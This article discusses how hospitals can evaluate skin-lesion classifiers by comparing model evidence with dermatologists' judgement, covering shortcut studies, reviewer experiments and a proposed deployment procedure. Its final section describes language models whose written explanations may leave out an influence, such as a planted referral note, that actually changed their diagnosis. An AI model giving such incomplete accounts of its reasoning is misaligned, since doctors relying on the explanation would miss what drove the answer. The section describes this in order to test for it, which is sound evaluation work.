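The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. It probably wouldn't cover a patient whose dermatologist uses a classifier but makes her own diagnosis. If the right did apply, "without the ink, the result would have been benign" would be a faithful and intelligible explanation of a bad diagnosis. The stronger legal objection to the ink classifier would be that it doesn't work in clinics that leave lesions unmarked. The AI Act addresses that separately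 by requiring high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and robust.

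## How domain experts can use the comparison to decide on deployment

None of these laws establishes whether a particular classifier is good enough for a hospital's own patients. A dermatologist can judge the evidence behind a diagnosis better than the engineers who built the classifier, so it makes sense to involve her in that decision. But she can't inspect thousands of heat maps, and people don't reliably reject a faulty model just because they have seen its explanations.

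### Half an hour with a melanoma classifier

Boggust and colleagues asked a dermatologist to judge a classifier from the overlap between its evidence and outlines of the lesions. The classifier was a standard image network they had trained on photographs from a public 2016 competition. Its balanced accuracy was 0.822 on the competition's validation images, which they used because the test images weren't public.

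The dermatologist spent 30 minutes with a program that showed each lesion's outline in yellow and LIME's selected patches in orange. The researchers showed him examples of each of the eight overlap patterns, and he chose what to look at next.

He began to trust the classifier when he saw that it had correctly classified some malignant lesions from the lesion itself, and said "obviously it does a pretty good job". Cases where it had used only part of a lesion worried him somewhat, especially when the unused part contained signs of cancer. He was particularly interested in cases where it had also used the surrounding skin. He wondered whether the model could detect "really subtle changes that we are not picking up" beyond the pigment, though an engineer might have counted these cases as faults.

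He then saw cases where the classifier had relied on skin away from the lesion or on artefacts in the photograph. Some artefacts occurred only in the dataset's benign images, so the classifier could use them to answer "benign". In a clinic, the same artefact could appear beside a melanoma. He would have tolerated a few such cases, but there were so many that he concluded, "I would discard the model."

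Boggust told MIT News that he had reached a confident decision in about half an hour. His decision was probably right, but the study didn't test it. Nobody removed the artefacts to see whether the answers changed, or tried the classifier on photographs from a clinic. He was only one dermatologist, and the model was a demonstration rather than a commercial product. He didn't review a sound model, so we don't know whether the same display would have led him to reject that too.

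The review also used only one saliency method, and another might have put different photographs in the worrying groups. *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques* compared five methods with the features dermatologists use to diagnose melanoma, and found significant agreement, especially for Grad-CAM. A hospital could make a classifier's reasoning look more like a dermatologist's by choosing Grad-CAM, but the higher agreement doesn't show that Grad-CAM's maps are more faithful to how the classifier reaches its decision.

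### Experiments on accepting or rejecting a model

In an early experiment, reported in the paper that introduced LIME, *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. All the wolves in its 20 training photographs stood in snow and none of the huskies did, so it learned to predict "wolf" whenever a photograph contained snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Eight were right, and the other two were a husky in snow labelled as a wolf and a wolf without snow labelled as a husky.

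At first, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After they saw LIME explanations of the same predictions, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The explanations probably helped, but the students were also seeing the photographs for a second time, and there was no control group that saw them twice without explanations. The study also didn't include a reliable classifier, so a student who distrusted every model would have got a perfect result.

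Another of their experiments did include a better model. Two classifiers sorted online posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. One was trained on the original posts, which contained misleading clues such as authors' names, and the other on posts with many of those clues removed.

| Classifier | Accuracy on posts from the same source | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
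| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone choosing by the usual test would have picked the wrong classifier. People recruited online, who weren't machine-learning experts, compared explanations from both and were good at identifying the one that worked better on the web pages. They did best when the researchers chose posts that together covered many of the important words, rather than posts at random. This is encouraging for hospitals comparing two products. But people can easily see that an author's name is irrelevant to religion, and a hospital with only one classifier has nothing to compare it with.

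People find it harder to judge one model on its own. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw pictures of dogs with the model's predictions and saliency maps, then rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

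With three types of saliency map, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on the background. Most participants noticed that the second model's maps didn't highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. They rejected models with other defects more firmly, but mainly because they saw the models give wrong answers. A model that uses a shortcut often gives right answers on familiar data, so testers who look for wrong answers can easily miss the shortcut.

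Adebayo and colleagues used the same scale in their 2022 study, where they warned some of the 200 participants about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median ratings.

| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept tests | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
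| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who got no warning were less willing to recommend the faulty model if they saw explanations, but their median rating of 3 means they were undecided rather than opposed. The warning lowered the faulty model's rating only with the concept tests, and it also lowered two ratings of the sound model. A hospital that simply tells its reviewers to be suspicious may therefore reject good classifiers.

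Later research asked experts more specific questions. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, a 2023 preprint by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, examined five skin-lesion classifiers, including two smartphone apps. A second AI model edited each photograph to make one version that the classifier labeled benign and one it labeled malignant. Without knowing these labels, two dermatologists independently judged which version looked more like a melanoma and listed the differences.

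All five classifiers relied heavily on how dark the lesion was, as dermatologists do. But the dermatologists found that some classifiers also relied on the texture of the surrounding skin or the colour balance of the photograph. The method can miss features that the editing model doesn't change or that the dermatologists don't notice. All five classifiers performed poorly on a set of photographs that none had trained on.

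*From Black-Box to Clinical Insight* (2026) used similar precautions for a system that detects cognitive impairment from speech. Two physicians reviewed the system's explanations without knowing its prediction, the true diagnosis or each other's ratings. However, all 70 explanations came from cases the system had classified correctly, so the review couldn't show whether the explanations are just as convincing when the system is wrong.

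### A procedure for a hospital

The following procedure combines findings from the research discussed so far. It isn't an established protocol, and the studies support its individual steps but not the sequence as a whole.

1. Specify where the hospital will use the classifier and what results it must achieve.
2. Ask specialists to record which evidence is admissible before they see any maps.
3. Check that the explanation method can find a planted shortcut.
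4. Score accuracy and overlap separately for each class and patient group.
5. Sort the disagreements into shortcuts, valid context, possible discoveries and annotation errors.
6. Alter each suspect feature and see whether the answers change.
7. Test the classifier at other sites, then run it silently in the clinic.
8. Deploy, restrict, repair or reject it.
9. Monitor it if it goes into use.

The description of the setting should include which cameras the clinic uses, whether staff mark lesions before photographing them, and what happens to a patient after a "benign" result. The hospital should also decide now how many missed melanomas it will accept, because it will be tempted to lower its standards once it has a favourite product.

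Specialists should list valid and suspect evidence before they see which parts of an image the model relied on, because they could probably think of a medical reason for almost anything a heatmap highlights. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) begins an audit this way. For a melanoma classifier, the valid concepts included asymmetry and a ragged border, and the suspect ones included rulers, plasters and red skin. The researchers then matched the network's internal units to these concepts and found that it used plasters and red skin as signs that a lesion was not melanoma. A hospital should add a third list for evidence that might be sound, such as the skin just beyond the lesion, so that reviewers don't dismiss a valid sign that specialists hadn't recognised.

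It also helps to write down what would prove an explanation wrong. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) proposes methods for falsifying explanations of medical image models. For example, if the explanation is that the classifier relies on the border, smoothing the border should change the score.

To test the explanation method, engineers can add a coloured dot to most of the malignant training photographs, train one copy of the classifier on them, and train another on the originals. The method should highlight the dot much more for the first copy. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) similarly added coughs to the training recordings of a model that recognises emotions. The explanations located the coughs well, with an AUROC of 0.92. But in the paper's example, the model trained on clean recordings also gave the cough some importance, so engineers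 need the copy trained on the originals for comparison. A hospital usually can't retrain a commercial product, so it would have to ask the supplier to run this test.

### Scoring and sorting the disagreements

Someone has to annotate the evidence a person would use, and hospital archives rarely include such annotations. Boggust and colleagues suggest that a few annotations may be enough for general research, but that a decision about a critical task may justify annotating a whole dataset.

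The hospital can look for some shortcuts without any maps. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, selects examples that contain a suspect cue but whose correct answer contradicts it. It then checks whether the classifier gives the answer associated with the cue more often than it does when the cue is absent. For ink, these examples are benign lesions with ink beside them. If the classifier calls 60 of 200 such lesions malignant (30 per cent), but only 80 of 800 benign lesions without ink (10 per cent), the difference is much too large to be chance. But surgeons might have marked the benign lesions that looked most suspicious, so the difference shows only that ink is worth testing. *UNMASK* likewise uses the comparison as a screen before testing altered examples.

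Where the model's evidence and the specialists' evidence differ, reviewers can use the following table to decide what to do.

| Explanation for the difference | What would support it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | The answer depends on the feature, which is linked to the diagnosis only by how people collected the data | Restrict, repair or reject the classifier |
| Valid context | Specialists accept the feature as evidence, and it will be present in the clinic | Add it to the admissible evidence |
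| Possible discovery | The answer depends on the feature, which still works at other sites for no known reason | Look for a cause, for example with tissue samples |
| Annotation error | A second specialist marks the image differently without seeing the map | Correct the annotation and score the image again |

Reviewers often can't choose between the first three until engineers have altered the feature. Engineers should remove ink from photographs that have it and add it to photographs that don't. They can also hide the whole lesion. If the classifier can still separate melanomas from moles, it must be using something other than the lesion. *Mask of truth* (2024) found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays by hiding parts of the images. The accuracy scores showed no shortcut in detecting glaucoma from photographs of the eye. But according to the study, shortcuts can be harder to see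 in those photographs, so a classifier that passes this test may still use one.

Engineers should also alter features in combination. SemanticLens tested a network that had learned to associate oxen with carts, palm trees and people. The network's "ox" score easily separated real pictures of oxen from generated pictures with only one of these features. When a picture contained all three and no ox, "ox" was among the network's top five answers more than half the time.

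### Trials, repairs and monitoring

External tests should include the ordinary mix of cases a clinic sees. HealthDay's *Performance of AI, Human Readers Compared for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* describes a June 2026 study of 1,117 everyday cases in which all the human readers outperformed a first-generation neural network. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), AI had previously matched or beaten dermatologists mostly under tightly controlled conditions.

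In *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), 78 per cent of the radiologists surveyed considered external validation crucial, and 74 per cent said the same of prospective validation, which tests a model on new cases as they arrive. They ranked a model's performance above the quality of its explanations.

In a silent trial, the classifier analyses new patients' photographs, but the doctors treating those patients don't see its answers. The hospital later compares the answers with the diagnoses. It also needs to follow up patients whose lesions seemed harmless, or it will overlook melanomas that both the doctor and the classifier missed. A silent trial can't show how doctors will respond to the classifier's answers, so the hospital should supervise the first period in which doctors see them.

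If the classifier fails only under certain conditions, the hospital can restrict its use, for example to photographs from one type of camera. If the problem is a shortcut, the supplier may be able to repair it by further training, but some repairs are superficial. In the SemanticLens melanoma test, the researchers disabled 40 of the 512 units in one layer because they responded to artefacts. Accuracy on clean photographs rose slightly, but adding a red tint still lowered accuracy on non-melanomas by more than 20 per cent. Retraining on photographs with artificial artefacts worked much better. Whichever repair is used, the hospital should test the repaired classifier as if it were a new product.

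Once the classifier is in use, the hospital should repeat the tests after every update or change of camera. It should also ask specialists to review a random sample of cases without seeing the classifier's answers. If they reviewed only cases where a doctor disagreed with the classifier, they would miss the mistakes that both made.

### A worked case

Suppose a hospital tests a classifier that correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 archived photographs. Reviewers find that 270 of those correct answers rely on background cues. If the cues become uninformative in the clinic and the classifier gets half of the 270 wrong, it loses 135 correct answers and its accuracy falls from 90 to 76.5 per cent.

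More generally, if a share *f* of the 270 fail, the accuracy is

(900 − 270*f*) / 1,000

The result ranges from 90 per cent if none fail to 63 per cent if all do. A hospital that requires 85 per cent can lose at most 50 of these answers, which is less than a fifth of them. Engineers can estimate *f* by replacing the backgrounds and counting how many answers become wrong. The estimate could be too pessimistic, because some of the original 100 mistakes may become right without the misleading cue. It could also be too optimistic if the maps did not show other cases that rely on the background.

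The overall accuracy doesn't show which patients the mistakes would harm. Suppose 300 of the lesions are melanomas and the classifier originally finds 270 of them. If the 270 answers that rely on the background are all for these melanomas, it will miss 165 melanomas in the clinic instead of 30. If the same share of correct answers relies on the background for melanomas and benign lesions, it will miss about 70. Its overall accuracy is 76.5 per cent in both cases.

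The hospital shouldn't deploy this classifier as it is. If the classifier relies on ink, restricting it to marked lesions would help little, because a surgeon already suspects those. Suppose the supplier retrains it, and it now scores 88 per cent on the archive and 86 per cent with the backgrounds replaced. Its archive score is lower than the original's, but it now meets the 85 per cent requirement with the backgrounds replaced, which is the test that matters. The hospital would still have to check how many melanomas it misses and test it at other sites.

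### What a clean sample can't rule out

A dermatologist might check 60 random cases and find none in which the model relied on artefacts. If the true rate were 5 per cent, the chance of this would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent. Rates much above 5 per cent are therefore unlikely, but a rate of about 5 per cent is still possible. In a clinic that photographs 10,000 lesions a year, a 5 per cent rate would mean 500 cases a year in which the model relied on artefacts.

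To rule out rates above about 1 per cent with the same confidence, she would need roughly 300 cases in which she found no reliance on an artefact. Small groups leave much more uncertainty. If only six of the 60 patients have dark skin, finding no problem among them is compatible with a rate of almost 40 per cent in that group. These figures also assume that she recognises every case of reliance on an artefact, which is doubtful given the experiments with saliency maps.

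The cases in Boggust and colleagues' review came from groups sorted by overlap, which is a good way to find faults quickly but can't show how common they are. A hospital should review cases sorted this way, and also a random sample of photographs to estimate how often the faults occur.

### When the model writes its reasons

A hospital can follow much the same steps with a language model that diagnoses from a photograph and explains the diagnosis in words. The specification must also include the exact model version and prompt, because a change to either can alter the answers and the explanations. Specialists still list the admissible evidence first, but the hospital also needs a separate test of faithfulness.

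The hospital could adapt the experiments with planted hints by adding "referred urgently" to the notes for 400 lesions and comparing the model's answers with and without it. Suppose the answer changes from "benign" to "malignant" in 50 cases. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the hospital should also run the original prompt twice. If 10 answers change in the same way between those runs, the added words probably caused about 40 of the 50 changes. If only 15 of the 50 explanations mention the urgent referral, a doctor who relied on the explanations would miss its influence in most of those 40 cases.

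The test should use the text that doctors will see, because a model may mention an influence in its chain of thought and leave it out of the final answer. The hospital should also repeat the test with other influences, such as ink in the photograph or a colleague's opinion, since a model may disclose one and not another. The screening in *UNMASK* can help find influences to test in referral notes. It measures whether a text classifier relies on a cue, without using anything a model writes about its reasons.

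The hospital should report the scores for expert criteria and faithfulness separately. If it averaged them, a high score for expert criteria could hide a low score for faithfulness. A model whose explanations often leave out what influenced its diagnosis might still be accurate enough to use. In that case, the hospital could show doctors only the diagnosis, because a convincing explanation may persuade them to accept a wrong diagnosis.
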